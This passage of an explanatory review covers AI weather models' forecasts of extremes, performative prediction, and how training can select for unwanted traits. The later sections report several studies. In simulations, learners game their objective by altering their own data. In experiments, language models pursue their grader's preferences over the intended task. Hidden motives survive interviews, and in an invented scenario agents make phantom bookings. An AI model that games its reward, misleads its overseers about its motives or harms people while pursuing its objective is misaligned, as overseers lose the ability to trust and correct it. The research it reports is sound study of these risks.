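For heat records, GraphCast has the smaller error when both models are scored against GraphCast's reference, and HRES has the smaller error when both are scored against its own. The main comparison by Zhang and colleagues scores each model against its own reference, which gives errors of 1.42 °C for GraphCast and 0.87 °C for HRES. Their additional test scored both models against the operational analysis and also favoured HRES, as the table suggests it would. The heat result therefore depends on which reference is closer to the truth. HRES's advantage on wind records is more robust because it had the smallest error against both references, although this test again included only records that occurred.

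### How the score changes the ranking

One way to compare an average fairly with a single simulation is to turn both into probabilities. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* by looking at what weather followed each forecast value at each place. In the example, a forecast of 39 °C would become a 25% chance of 37 °C, a 50% chance of 39 °C and a 25% chance of 41 °C. The mean forecast would then include the risk of a record, which it had left out before.

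They applied the method to forecasts of temperature, wind, pressure and rain for 2020. GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, and the ranking stayed largely the same up to record-breaking levels. The conversion used the same outcomes later used to score the forecasts, so the result shows how much information the forecasts contained. A forecaster working in real time might not be able to extract all of that information.

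In October, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and two colleagues, 2026) examined why the published rankings conflict. The team scored versions of the models adapted for operational use against the operational analysis for 2022. The table shows how the models handled heat records, combining forecasts from 1 to 10 days ahead.

| Model | Records missed | Share of forecast records that were false alarms | Records forecast per record observed |
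|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES forecast about 50% more heat records than occurred, while the learned models forecast too few. HRES generally scored better when the team evaluated only observed records, but the learned models scored better at longer forecast lengths when the score also counted false alarms. That second score is also biased, because it penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as an equally large miss. After the team corrected for the models' tendency to forecast too many or too few extremes, the forecasts were about equally informative, though Pangu-Weather's were somewhat less so.

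The better raw forecast therefore depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. A city that can open cooling centres cheaply but would lose many lives in an unexpected heatwave has reason to prefer HRES's pattern of errors. An operator who has to shut down a factory at every warning might prefer Aurora's.

### Forecasts that give probabilities

Newer learned models produce an ensemble of possible outcomes, so researchers can compare them directly with ECMWF's ensemble. Wessel and colleagues tested two of them, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, on heat over land in 2022. They used the Brier score, the average of

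(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability of a record, and o is 1 if the record occurs and 0 if it doesn't. In the earlier example, a forecast of 25% every time scores 0.19, a forecast of 0% scores 0.25 and a forecast of 100% scores 0.75. Lower is better, so always forecasting a record no longer pays.

Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for heat records was 24% lower than the ECMWF ensemble's, and GenCast's was 21% lower. Depending on the forecast length, 39–45% of records were hotter than every member of the ECMWF ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for GenCast. On 19 July 2022, when London broke its record, the temperature was higher than in any ECMWF simulation, even 12 hours ahead, while both learned models gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one.

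A simple statistical correction of the ECMWF ensemble reduced the share of records it missed to 9–16%, but its Brier score was still worse than the learned models'. The results here also depended on the reference data. They were mixed against ERA5, and ECMWF's ensemble had the better Brier score for records at some forecast lengths. The learned models again did better against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, which neither had trained on directly. Their Brier scores for records were 7–10% lower than ECMWF's at three days and 16–19% lower at three and a half.

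Wessel and colleagues defined records by the years 1979–2017, but WeatherNext 2 had probably trained on data up to 2021, so some of these records may have been within its training range. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this problem by using records from 1979–2021. They compared WeatherNext 2 and three other learned ensembles with ECMWF's for 2022, and measured how far a new value x went beyond the old record r:

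depth = (x − r) / s

Here s is the standard deviation of the yearly extremes for that place and month. If the old record is 40 °C and s is 1.5 °C, a temperature of 43 °C has a depth of 2. The main score covers all days but counts only errors in the part of the forecast beyond a chosen threshold. The table shows how much lower this score was for the four learned ensembles than for ECMWF's, with ERA5 as the reference.

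| Threshold for heat | 2 days ahead | 10 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The old record | 18–34% | 2–10% |
| A depth of 2 | 55–62% | 26–46% |

Much of the growing advantage came from days without a record, so it is weaker evidence of extrapolation than it appears. ECMWF's ensemble forecast heat records with a depth above 2 about eight times as often as they occurred in ERA5, and these false alarms worsened its score. Only 28 cases reached that depth, and in those WeatherNext 2's overall error was 18% larger than ECMWF's. Part of the advantage may also arise because the thresholds come from ERA5, which suits models trained on ERA5.

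The evidence for cold is better. In the 203 cases with a depth above 2, all four learned ensembles predicted how far the temperature fell below the threshold more accurately than ECMWF did two days ahead, and WeatherNext 2's error was about half of ECMWF's. For wind, three of the four did better than ECMWF at the old record, but two of those three lost their lead for deeper records at longer forecast lengths. The fourth, a small version of GenCast, was worse than ECMWF throughout.

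These results contradict a general claim that learned models fail beyond local records, but they are weaker evidence that such models can forecast events unlike any in their training data. This is because a record temperature for March may be ordinary for June in the same town, and a record for one region may be common in another. The withheld-cyclone test is stricter because it removed comparable storms from the whole tropics. The argument about average forecasts can't explain its result, since all versions of the model had the same training objective and differed only in their data. But the test used one early model that doesn't produce probabilities, and none of the four later studies repeated it with a newer one.

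### Hurricane forecasts

Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested learned ensembles on real tropical cyclones. For about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave a higher probability to the storm's actual position than ECMWF's ensemble did. But FGN and GenCast tended to underestimate the strongest winds, while ECMWF's ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average. The withheld-cyclone test had similarly produced good forecasts of storms' paths and poor forecasts of their strength.

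The learned models also located the dangerous parts of a storm, the areas of strongest wind and lowest pressure, more accurately. FGN did best at nearly all forecast lengths, followed by GenCast and then ECMWF's ensemble. This comparison adjusted for each model's tendency to make winds too weak or too strong. Chalumeau and colleagues note that learned models are now entering operational trials, including for cyclone forecasting. Google DeepMind has worked with the US National Hurricane Center on its cyclone model since 2025.

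These results are good evidence that learned models can help forecasters with dangerous weather. They are less useful for judging how well the models extrapolate, because they combine all hurricane-strength storms, most of which are weaker than the strongest in the training data.

### What short forecasts leave open

A forecast for next week starts from measurements that already include the effects of warming so far. If the sea is unusually hot, the model receives that heat as an input and only has to predict how the weather develops over a few days. The next forecast starts from new measurements, so errors from the previous one do not carry over, whereas a climate emulator that runs to 2060 has no new measurements to correct it along the way.

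Developers can also retrain a weather model as the climate changes. The version of GraphCast that Zhang and colleagues tested on 2020 was trained on data up to 2019. If a region warms by 0.03 °C a year, retraining every year keeps the gap between the latest training data and the current climate to about 0.03 °C. The gap would be about 1 °C for a model trained on data up to 2026 and applied to 2060.

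An emulator can also make good short forecasts while getting the long-run climate wrong. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, trained an emulator on 100 years of output from PlaSim, a fairly simple physics-based climate model. They used it to simulate 50,000 summers and counted week-long heat waves in France and the US Midwest. The emulator got the frequency of these heat waves wrong, even for those that occur about once a decade.

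The same emulator worked well for choosing which simulations to continue in the physics-based model, PlaSim. Lancelin and colleagues ran 400 PlaSim simulations in parallel and regularly used the emulator to forecast which were heading towards a heat wave. They duplicated the promising ones, dropped others, and corrected the probabilities to account for this selection. The method gave accurate frequencies for heat waves as rare as once in 50,000 years, with as little as about a hundredth of the usual computation for the rarest events. The emulator's forecasts were good enough to rank the simulations, but its own heat-wave frequencies were wrong even though the climate in PlaSim was not changing.

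## The theory of models that change the data they will meet

A heatwave arrives whether or not a model forecast it, but the height of a flood can depend on the forecast. In the earlier reservoir example, a forecast of 900 cubic metres per second led to a peak of 600, and a forecast of 600 to a peak of 900, because the operator released water only after the higher forecast. Suppose the operator's response varies steadily between these two cases:

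peak = 1,500 − forecast

A forecast of 750 now comes true, even though people act on it.

Economists argued about forecasts that change their own outcomes long before machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in their survey *Performative Prediction* that Oskar Morgenstern held in 1928 that any influential economic forecast would invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a correct public forecast exists if the outcome stays within fixed bounds and depends continuously on the forecast. This is because, under those conditions, the curve of outcomes against forecasts must cross the line where the two are equal.

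A sudden response can remove the crossing, so that no forecast comes true. If the operator releases a fixed amount of water whenever the forecast is above 800, the peak will be 900 after any forecast up to 800 and 600 after any higher forecast.

Even when a correct forecast exists, developers may not reach it by refitting. With the steady response, if they refit the model to the latest flood each time, its forecasts alternate between 600 and 900 and never equal the correct value, 750.

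### When retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, extended the idea from single forecasts to trained models. They write θ for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of inputs and outcomes that arises once people use that model. D is the distribution map. The deployment error becomes

PR(θ) = E_{Z∼D(θ)}[ℓ(Z; θ)]

where Z is one case, with its inputs and outcome, and ℓ is the loss. This quantity is the performative risk. The parameters appear in it twice because they determine both the predictions and the data.

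Developers usually deal with a shift by retraining on recent data. In the theory, each retraining picks the parameters with the lowest average loss on the data that the previous model produced. A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same parameters.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < μ/β

The sensitivity ε is the most the data can move, in earth mover's distance, for each unit of change in the parameters. β is the most the slope of the loss can change for each unit of change in the data or the parameters. μ (γ in Perdomo and colleagues' notation) is the minimum curvature of the loss, or the least its slope can change for each unit of change in the parameters. If two models' parameters differ by 1, their data differ by at most ε, which changes the slope by at most εβ. Retraining cancels this change by moving the parameters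 at most εβ/μ. If εβ/μ is below 1, each round of retraining brings the model closer to the stable point.

Suppose a model consists of one number θ, its forecast of a video's views in thousands, and the website promotes videos with high forecasts. The average outcome is 10 + εθ, and the random variation around it is always the same. With squared loss, the best forecast is the average of the data, so each retraining sets

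new θ = 10 + ε · old θ

The slope of (y − θ)² with respect to θ is 2(θ − y). It changes by 2 for each unit change in θ or y, so μ and β are both 2, and the limit on ε is 1.

| ε | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 20 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 10 | 22 | 36.4 | 53.7 | Grows without limit |
| −0.5 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 6.25 | 6.67 |

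A negative ε describes a self-defeating forecast, as when drivers avoid a road that an app expects to be busy. The condition then applies to the absolute value of ε, so forecasts still settle when ε is −0.5, but they alternate between too high and too low as they do. In the flood example, ε is −1, exactly at the limit, so the forecasts alternate forever.

Retraining can also fail if the loss lacks the required shape. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a linear loss in which retraining jumps between two extremes, however weakly the data respond to the model. The condition is therefore hard to relax for this kind of retraining, although a problem that doesn't meet it won't necessarily go wrong.

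### Stable models and optimal models

A stable model has the lowest error of any model on the data it produces. An optimal model has the lowest performative risk, which means the lowest error when each model is tested on the data it would itself produce. In the video example with ε = 0.5, the forecast of 20 is both stable and optimal. The stable and optimal models can differ when a model affects how predictable the outcomes are.

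Perdomo and colleagues demonstrate this with a biased coin, which can stand for a loan. Let X be 1 for borrowers in a riskier group and −1 for those in a safer group. The model predicts a default probability of ½ + θX, and the bank charges more interest where the prediction is high. With invented numbers, the actual probability is

½ + 0.1X + 0.25θX

If nobody reacted to the predictions, the last term would vanish and the best θ would be 0.1. With the reaction, the performative risk under squared loss is

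PR(θ) = 0.25 − 0.2θ + 0.5θ²

| Model | θ | Predicted default, riskier group | Actual default, riskier group | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.133 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0.2322 |
| Optimal | 0.200 | 70.0% | 65.0% | 0.2300 |

The optimal model overstates the difference in risk between the two groups. Its predictions are off by 5 percentage points, but they make the riskier group more likely to default and the safer group more likely to repay. Both groups' outcomes are then closer to certain, which makes them easier to predict.

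Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this second way of achieving low error "steering", as opposed to "learning". On the data that the stable model produces, the exaggerating model would have an error of 0.2367, compared with 0.2322 for the stable model. Once the bank uses the exaggerating model, the data change and the model's error drops to 0.2300. Ordinary retraining would never find this model, but rewarding a system for low error after release would favor steering. The riskier borrowers would be worse off because more of them would default.

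A stable model can also be very inaccurate. In the video example with ε = 1.2, suppose the website limits forecasts to between 0 and 100,000 views. Retraining raises the forecast to 100,000 in the seventh round, and it stays there because no permitted forecast fits the resulting data better. The videos then average 130,000 views, so the forecast is 30,000 too low, which is the largest error of any permitted forecast. A forecast of 0 would have led to 10,000 views and an error of 10,000.

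Perdomo and colleagues show that when the data respond weakly to the model and the loss is strongly curved, a stable model is at most 2Lε/μ from an optimal one. Here ε measures the strength of the response, μ measures the curvature of the loss, and L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. When the response is strong, developers have to look for the optimal model directly, which is much harder. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers can check stability with data from one model, but to confirm that a model is optimal they would have to know what data every other model would produce.

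### Learning from the whole history

Retraining only on the latest data discards evidence of how people responded to earlier models. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, proved that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it combines data from several earlier models. In the flood example, for instance, if the developers forecast the average of all past peaks, their forecasts go from 900 to 600 to 750 and then stay at 750.

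When the operator acts only on forecasts above 800, averaging cannot produce a correct forecast, because none exists. The forecasts approach 800 and are sometimes slightly above it. About two thirds of the floods peak at 900 and one third at 600, an average of 800. Every forecast is wrong by about 100 or 200, but no fixed forecast would have fitted those floods better.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, turned this into a general result. A learning method has no regret if its average loss over many rounds eventually matches or beats that of the best single model chosen with hindsight. They proved that developers who pick at random among all the models such a method produced get a mixture that is close to stable. The result requires no assumption about how people respond to the models, so it holds even when their response is sudden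 or very strong.

Mixing also avoids a computational barrier. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) showed that once εβ/μ exceeds 1, finding one stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies that no player gains by changing alone. Computer scientists doubt that a fast general method exists for either problem. Finding a stable model remains this hard even with squared loss and data that respond linearly to the model. The result concerns models with many parameters, and the one-number video example can still be solved by hand.

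Neither result makes the outcome good for the people affected. The town in the flood example would prefer a forecast of 900 every time, even though it would always be 300 too high, because the operator would always release water and the peak would stay at 600. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) also proves that developers can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, even when the predictions shape the outcomes, but adds that such predictions are not always desirable.

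### Outside drift and feedback together

A flood forecaster in a warming catchment faces an operator who reacts to the forecast and a climate that changes regardless. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, combine the two kinds of shift in one formula:

D_t(θ) = (1 − α)D(θ) + αP_t

In round t, a share 1 − α of the data responds to the model. The remaining share α comes from P_t, which may change over time but doesn't depend on the model. Lee and Zrnic also let α vary between rounds.

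Take the video example with ε = 1.2, where retraining ran away. Now let half the views come from people who ignore the website's promotion, with a fixed average of 10. The overall average is

0.5(10 + 1.2θ) + 0.5 × 10 = 10 + 0.6θ

Starting from 0, retraining gives 10, 16, 19.6 and 21.8, and eventually settles at 25. Retraining is more stable when part of the population does not react to the model. The general condition becomes ε < μ/((1 − α)β), which raises the limit on ε in this example from 1 to 2.

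This helps less if the outside part drifts. If the average of P_t rises by 1 each round, the stable point rises by 1.25 each round, because the feedback amplifies the drift. The model always learns from the previous round, so its forecasts end up 1.25 too low on average. If the other half of the views did not respond to the model either, the same drift would make the forecasts only 0.5 too low. A developer who measured the drift but ignored the feedback would underestimate the error.

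Lee and Zrnic's theorem puts an upper limit on the total extra loss from retraining, compared with using each round's stable model. The limit grows with the total distance the stable model moves from round to round, so fast outside change makes the stable model harder to track.

Feedback causes a different problem for developers who want the optimal model, because it changes the shape of the performative risk. In the loan example, the coefficient of θ² would be 1 without feedback, 0.75 if half the borrowers reacted and 0.5 if all did. A lower coefficient makes the curve flatter, so the best model is harder to distinguish from similar models. In other problems, the curve can become a hump even when retraining would converge. A search that moves downhill in small steps then ends at an edge of the search range.

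One way to search is to give two slightly different models to two halves of the population, compare the results and move towards the better one. Lee and Zrnic prove that this can work when the performative risk is bowl-shaped, but their limit on the extra loss grows with the number of parameters, so the guarantee has little practical value for a model with billions of them.

They also simulated credit scoring, using data on 30,000 people and a formula for how applicants would change their features to improve their scores. When the outside population changed at random each round, retraining did better if that population's share shrank quickly, but when the outside population stayed fixed, retraining did better if its share remained large. These results agree with the theory, but they are not evidence of how real applicants behave, because the formula determined the applicants' reactions.

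### The argument that strong optimisers undermine themselves

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, extend these ideas to AI systems that act repeatedly among people, organisations and other AI systems. Their term for endogenous shift in this setting is endogenous non-stationarity: once a system is in use, others adapt to it, and the same action leads to different results than before. The cost of this is the train-test-deploy gap,

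gap = J_train − J_deploy

where J_train is the system's expected total reward under the conditions of its historical data, and J_deploy is its expected total reward after others have adapted.

In the opening scenario, three competing AI systems book restaurant tables and learn to make phantom reservations to get as many confirmed seats as possible for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking. Each system does what its objective requires, but people go without dinner while tables stand empty in fully booked restaurants.

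Trivedi and colleagues argue that the more aggressively a system exploits patterns in past behaviour, the faster others adapt and remove those patterns. Beyond some point, better performance in training would mean worse performance in use. Their formal version has five premises:

1. Others respond to the system in whatever way serves them best.
2. Their responses change smoothly as the system changes.
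3. If they did not respond, better performance in training would also mean better performance in use.
4. Their responses harm the system's performance.
5. The responses are large enough to outweigh the direct gain.

The conclusion follows by adding two effects:

change in J_deploy = direct gain + (effect of the responses per unit) × (amount of response)

Suppose an improvement to a booking system would gain 3 tables an evening if restaurants did nothing, and each countermeasure they take reduces that gain by 2. The improvement still gains 1 table after one countermeasure, but loses 1 after two.

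The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends mostly on premises 4 and 5, which the proof assumes. Trivedi and colleagues argue that responses grow with capability because deeper exploitation gives others a stronger incentive to adapt. This is plausible where one side's gain is the other's loss, as with phantom bookings, but they don't prove that it holds in general.

How much a model changes its surroundings may depend as much on its number of users as on its capability. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a traffic app with millions of users can change the traffic, while a small competitor's predictions have less effect. In a simple economic model they describe, competition between just two firms removes each one's power to steer people if their services are perfect substitutes. A mediocre system that everyone uses could therefore lead people to adapt more than an excellent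 one with few users.

Premise 4 also fails wherever the reaction helps the system. In the loan example, the lowest possible error without any reaction is 0.24, but the stable model's error is 0.2322 because borrowers' outcomes move towards the predictions. An AI assistant's performance would also rise if people learned what it does well and brought it more of those tasks. These cases count against the claim that optimisation undermines itself, but they offer little reassurance about people's welfare, since the reaction makes the riskier borrowers default more often.

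Another objection is that a capable system could learn to predict the responses to its predictions. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) describes a way to do this when predictions influence the outcome but not the inputs. Developers record each prediction and use it as an extra input when they train a new model of the outcome. For floods, the new model's inputs would include the storm data and the forecast that the operator saw.

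This has the same difficulty as the evaporation example, where radiation and temperature always rose together. If the old model always forecast 900 for a certain kind of storm, we cannot use the record to separate the effect of the storm from that of the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that the method can identify the effect of the predictions if they included suitable random variation, but can fail if they were a continuous function of the inputs with no randomness. Randomising which videos to promote would be much easier than randomising flood warnings.

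Trivedi and colleagues give three reasons why prediction would fall short even for a very capable system:

- No past data show how people respond to a system more capable than any before it.
- People may react to the fact that the system predicts them.
- The combinations of possible responses are too numerous to model.

The lack of past data is the strongest of these reasons, and it is the extrapolation problem again. A gradual release would reduce it by providing data on weaker versions, if people respond to the next version in a similar way. The reaction to being predicted is less of a barrier than they suggest. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that a forecast can allow for its own effect, and Farina and Perdomo's mixture is stable without any model of the response. However, a stable result is not necessarily a good one, and good results are hard to find because there are so many possible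 responses.

They add that unilateral prediction and control would be illegitimate in an open society even if they worked, because people must be able to contest decisions that affect them. This is a reason to reject such a system, but it doesn't show that the system would perform worse.

### Tests that respond to the system

Trivedi and colleagues trace the gap partly to how developers build large AI systems. Developers train these systems on fixed collections of text, adjust them against fixed reward models and score them on fixed benchmarks, none of which change when the systems improve. Such scores cannot measure the effect of adaptation.

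They propose dynamic evaluation, in which the system faces simulated people, organisations or other AI systems that adjust their strategies to it. They say no current evaluation meets all the requirements. The score would depend on how the simulated parties learn and how far ahead they reason, so developers would have to calibrate these parties against real behaviour. As with a perfect-model test of a climate emulator, success would show only that the system can cope with the simulation, which may differ from the world.

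A trial with real users can also understate a model's error. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routing app released first in San Francisco and then across the Bay Area. In the worst case, the trial users behave in ways that confirm the app's predictions, while the wider population does the opposite. The error would then be small in the trial and large after the full release.

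Rodemann and colleagues derived limits on this difference and applied them to German employment records, where an agency's predictions could determine who receives job training. The limit rises as the agency uses the predictions to give more people job training, so the agency can be less certain that the model works elsewhere. The limit describes the worst case, and the actual error may be far smaller.

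### Assumptions that large AI systems violate

The basic retraining theorem requires a loss that curves upwards everywhere, like a bowl. A large neural network's loss doesn't have this shape as a function of its weights, so the theorem doesn't apply. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) avoids part of the problem by treating the data as dependent on the network's predictions instead of its weights. Squared loss is bowl-shaped as a function of the prediction, even if the network is complicated. The approach still assumes a limit on how strongly the data respond to the predictions.

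Farina and Perdomo's theorem has no such requirement itself, but it needs a learning method with no regret. The methods they discuss, including gradient descent, have that guarantee only for convex losses, a slightly broader class of bowl-shaped functions. Developers would also have to keep many old models in use and choose among them at random, whereas they usually replace a model with its successor.

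The basic theorem also assumes that a small change in the model has a small effect on the data. But many decisions have a threshold, such as whether a bank approves a loan or a company adopts an AI system, so a slight improvement in the model could change many people's behaviour at once. Averaging over a large population smooths out thresholds that differ between individuals, but not a rule that an institution applies to everyone.

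In the basic theory, a given model always produces the same data, no matter what came before it. Farina and Perdomo give music recommendation as a counterexample, because a listener's taste depends on everything the service has recommended so far. A weaker form of their theorem covers such cases. It shows that no single fixed model would have done better on the data that the actual sequence of models produced, but not what data a different sequence would have produced. A system could therefore meet this guarantee at every stage while gradually changing people's skills or preferences.

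Several systems usually operate at once. Farina and Perdomo cite an earlier result by Narang and colleagues for developers who retrain at the same time. Each developer has a value of εβ/μ, and the square root of the sum of the squared values must be below 1. If each value is 0.5, three developers meet the condition at 0.87, but four reach exactly 1 and fail it, even though each would be well within the limit alone. Farina and Perdomo also remove this condition, provided every developer uses a no-regret method.

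Models that generate text or images can also change their future training data directly, without anyone acting on a prediction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite a result by Bertrand and colleagues that retraining such models converges if the share of generated material in the new training data is small enough. Developers can partly control that share by choosing what they train on, unlike the sensitivity of a whole society to an AI system.

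## Experiments and field data on AI systems that change their surroundings

The exaggerating model in the loan example lowers its error by changing who defaults. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses small simulations to test which training methods produce models like this.

Krueger and colleagues call endogenous shift "auto-induced distributional shift." Such a shift can be welcome, as when a collision alarm makes drivers brake and so prevents the crashes it predicts. The researchers were concerned with learners that improve their scores by changing their data when nobody wants them to.

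### Learners that gain by changing their own data

In the first simulation, a learner predicts two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. However, if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 at the next step. Suppose both numbers have a variance of 1. A learner that always predicts 0 for both has an expected squared error of 1 + 1 = 2 per step. One that always predicts 0 for the first and 0.51 for the second has a larger error on the second number, 1 + 0.51², but no error on the first, because its own predictions keep that number at 0. Its total error is about 1.26.

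The second simulation is a game that a learner plays against its own previous move. The table shows its reward in each round.

| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last round | 0 | +0.5 |
| Defected last round | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the next. Krueger and colleagues trained learners to maximise only the current reward, so they should defect every time. A learner that cooperates gives up reward now to improve its future conditions, which is the behaviour the test is meant to detect.

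Learners trained in the ordinary way almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that had made their own conditions easier scored better, so the method copied them. In large populations, learners often failed the tests, although the measure of success had not changed.

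Selection among learners was not the only cause. A method called Q-learning, which estimates the average reward of each action, also failed in some runs. Let w be the share of a learner's observations in which it repeated its previous action. Its estimates are then

defect: 0.5 − w

cooperate: w − 1

When w is 0.5, defecting has the higher estimated value, at 0 compared with −0.5 for cooperating. The two estimates are equal at w = 0.75, and above that cooperating has the higher one. Learners tend to repeat their actions, so the estimates can stay close together. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating in about 80–90% of rounds.

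Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from any sacrifice it makes. Swapping brought the unwanted behaviour close to its normal level in both tests, but learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time when populations were small and replacement was very frequent.

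The last simulation was of a news service. Users who liked the top article came back more often than those who didn't, which changed the mix of users (a covariate shift). Seeing an article also increased a user's interest in its topic (a concept shift). In 20 pairs of runs, recommenders with population-based training became accurate sooner than ordinary ones and changed users' interests faster and further. Typically, only one type of user remained after a few hundred steps. At equal accuracy, these recommenders changed users more than ordinary ones did only when accuracy exceeded about 60%, so weak learners did not benefit from the effect. Context swapping did not work in this simulation.

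The simulation records every user's interests, so Krueger and colleagues could measure these shifts exactly. They could also run the same service with and without population-based training to isolate the effect of the training method. But they wrote the users' reactions into the program, so the experiment provides no evidence about how strongly real readers respond to recommendations.

### Selection in the training of language models

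Developers now train large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task several times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Like population-based training, this method selects behavior by its results and can spread traits that nobody chose to reward.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this process with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form,

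change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) / (average of w)

Here z is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the weight that training gives the answer. Suppose a model writes four answers. Two are bulleted lists, with weights of 3 and 2, and two are plain paragraphs, with weights of 2 and 1. The covariance of z and w is 0.25 and the average weight is 2, so the share of lists rises by 0.25/2 = 0.125, from 50% to 62.5%. The share can rise this way even if the grader ignored the format. In a small simulated model whose reward depended only on the quality of its answers, a trait became more common if it was positively correlated with quality and less common if the correlation was negative, and a trait that no answer displayed could not spread.

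*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tests a related equation on real training runs:

dR/dt = κησ_R

R is the average reward, σ_R is the spread of rewards among answers to the same prompt, and κη is a constant. When all the answers earn the same reward, σ_R is zero and training cannot favor any of them. The developers fitted the constant on one run and predicted how much each part of the reward would rise in 318 runs. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79, so the predictions accounted for about 62% of the variation. The developers used such forecasts to design filters and reward changes that reduced unwanted behaviors, including unnecessary formatting.

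Training might select for reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will score highly and does that instead of the intended task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper predicts that more varied training, with the same total computation, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches the same hypothesis from a toy model.

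An invented example shows why variety in training environments could matter. Suppose each training step doubles the weight of every strategy that earned reward, and training lasts 20 steps. A habit suited to one environment starts with a weight of 1,000, and reward-seeking starts with 1. With a single environment, both double 20 times, so the habit stays 1,000 times as heavy. With four environments and five steps in each, each environment's habit doubles only five times, to 32,000. Reward-seeking still doubles 20 times, to about 1,050,000, which makes it about 33 times as heavy as any of the habits. This assumes that reward-seeking earns as much as the habit in every environment, which may not be true if working out what the grader rewards is difficult or wastes effort.

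Evidence that reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking at all is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run. They used synthetic documents to teach each version that its grader preferred one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions more often did what the grader preferred. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on one model, and Olmo's training may differ from o3's in many ways. Both experiments compared models with more and less reinforcement learning, so neither tests the prediction about variety.

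### Motives that the training data cannot separate

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, whenever the grader is right, a model that aims for a high score behaves like one that aims to do the task well. The two aims are hard to tell apart, like radiation and temperature in the evaporation example. Some developers try to influence early on which aim a model learns, using alignment midtraining. Before teaching a language model to act as an assistant, they train it on documents that describe how it should behave, hoping it will apply the same principles in situations its later training does not cover.

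Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested this in an invented world where a model assigns trading voyages to ships' crews. If its motive is profit, the model should choose the cheapest crew. If its motive is to follow a charter of fairness rules, it should choose the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year, with further rules for ties. For example, if crew A charges 100 coins and has had 12 voyages, and crew B charges 150 and has had 3, the model should choose A for profit but B under the charter.

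The team trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with roughly 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of documents about one of the motives. They then trained it on 8,192 ambiguous example assignments, in which the cheapest crew was also the charter's choice. In a second version, they replaced 164 of these examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive. Finally, they tested the model on cases where the two motives favoured different crews.

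| Midtraining documents | Example assignments | Choices that followed the midtraining |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | All ambiguous | 90% |
| Charter | 2% favour profit | 13% |
| Profit | All ambiguous | 92% |
| Profit | 2% favour the charter | 46% |

Midtraining had the same role as the starting weights in the evaporation example. It decided the outcome as long as the later data fitted both motives equally well, but a few examples that distinguished the motives had more influence than millions of words of description. In one sense the model learned correctly, because all of those examples supported the same motive. The result is worrying because real training data contain mistakes, and a 2% error rate in grading would not be unusual.

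A developer who relied on interviews with the models would have missed the change. In conversation, the two charter-trained models showed similar knowledge of the charter and endorsed it at about the same rate, although one followed it in 90% of cases and the other in 13%. Emulators that pass standard tests can fail silently in the same way.

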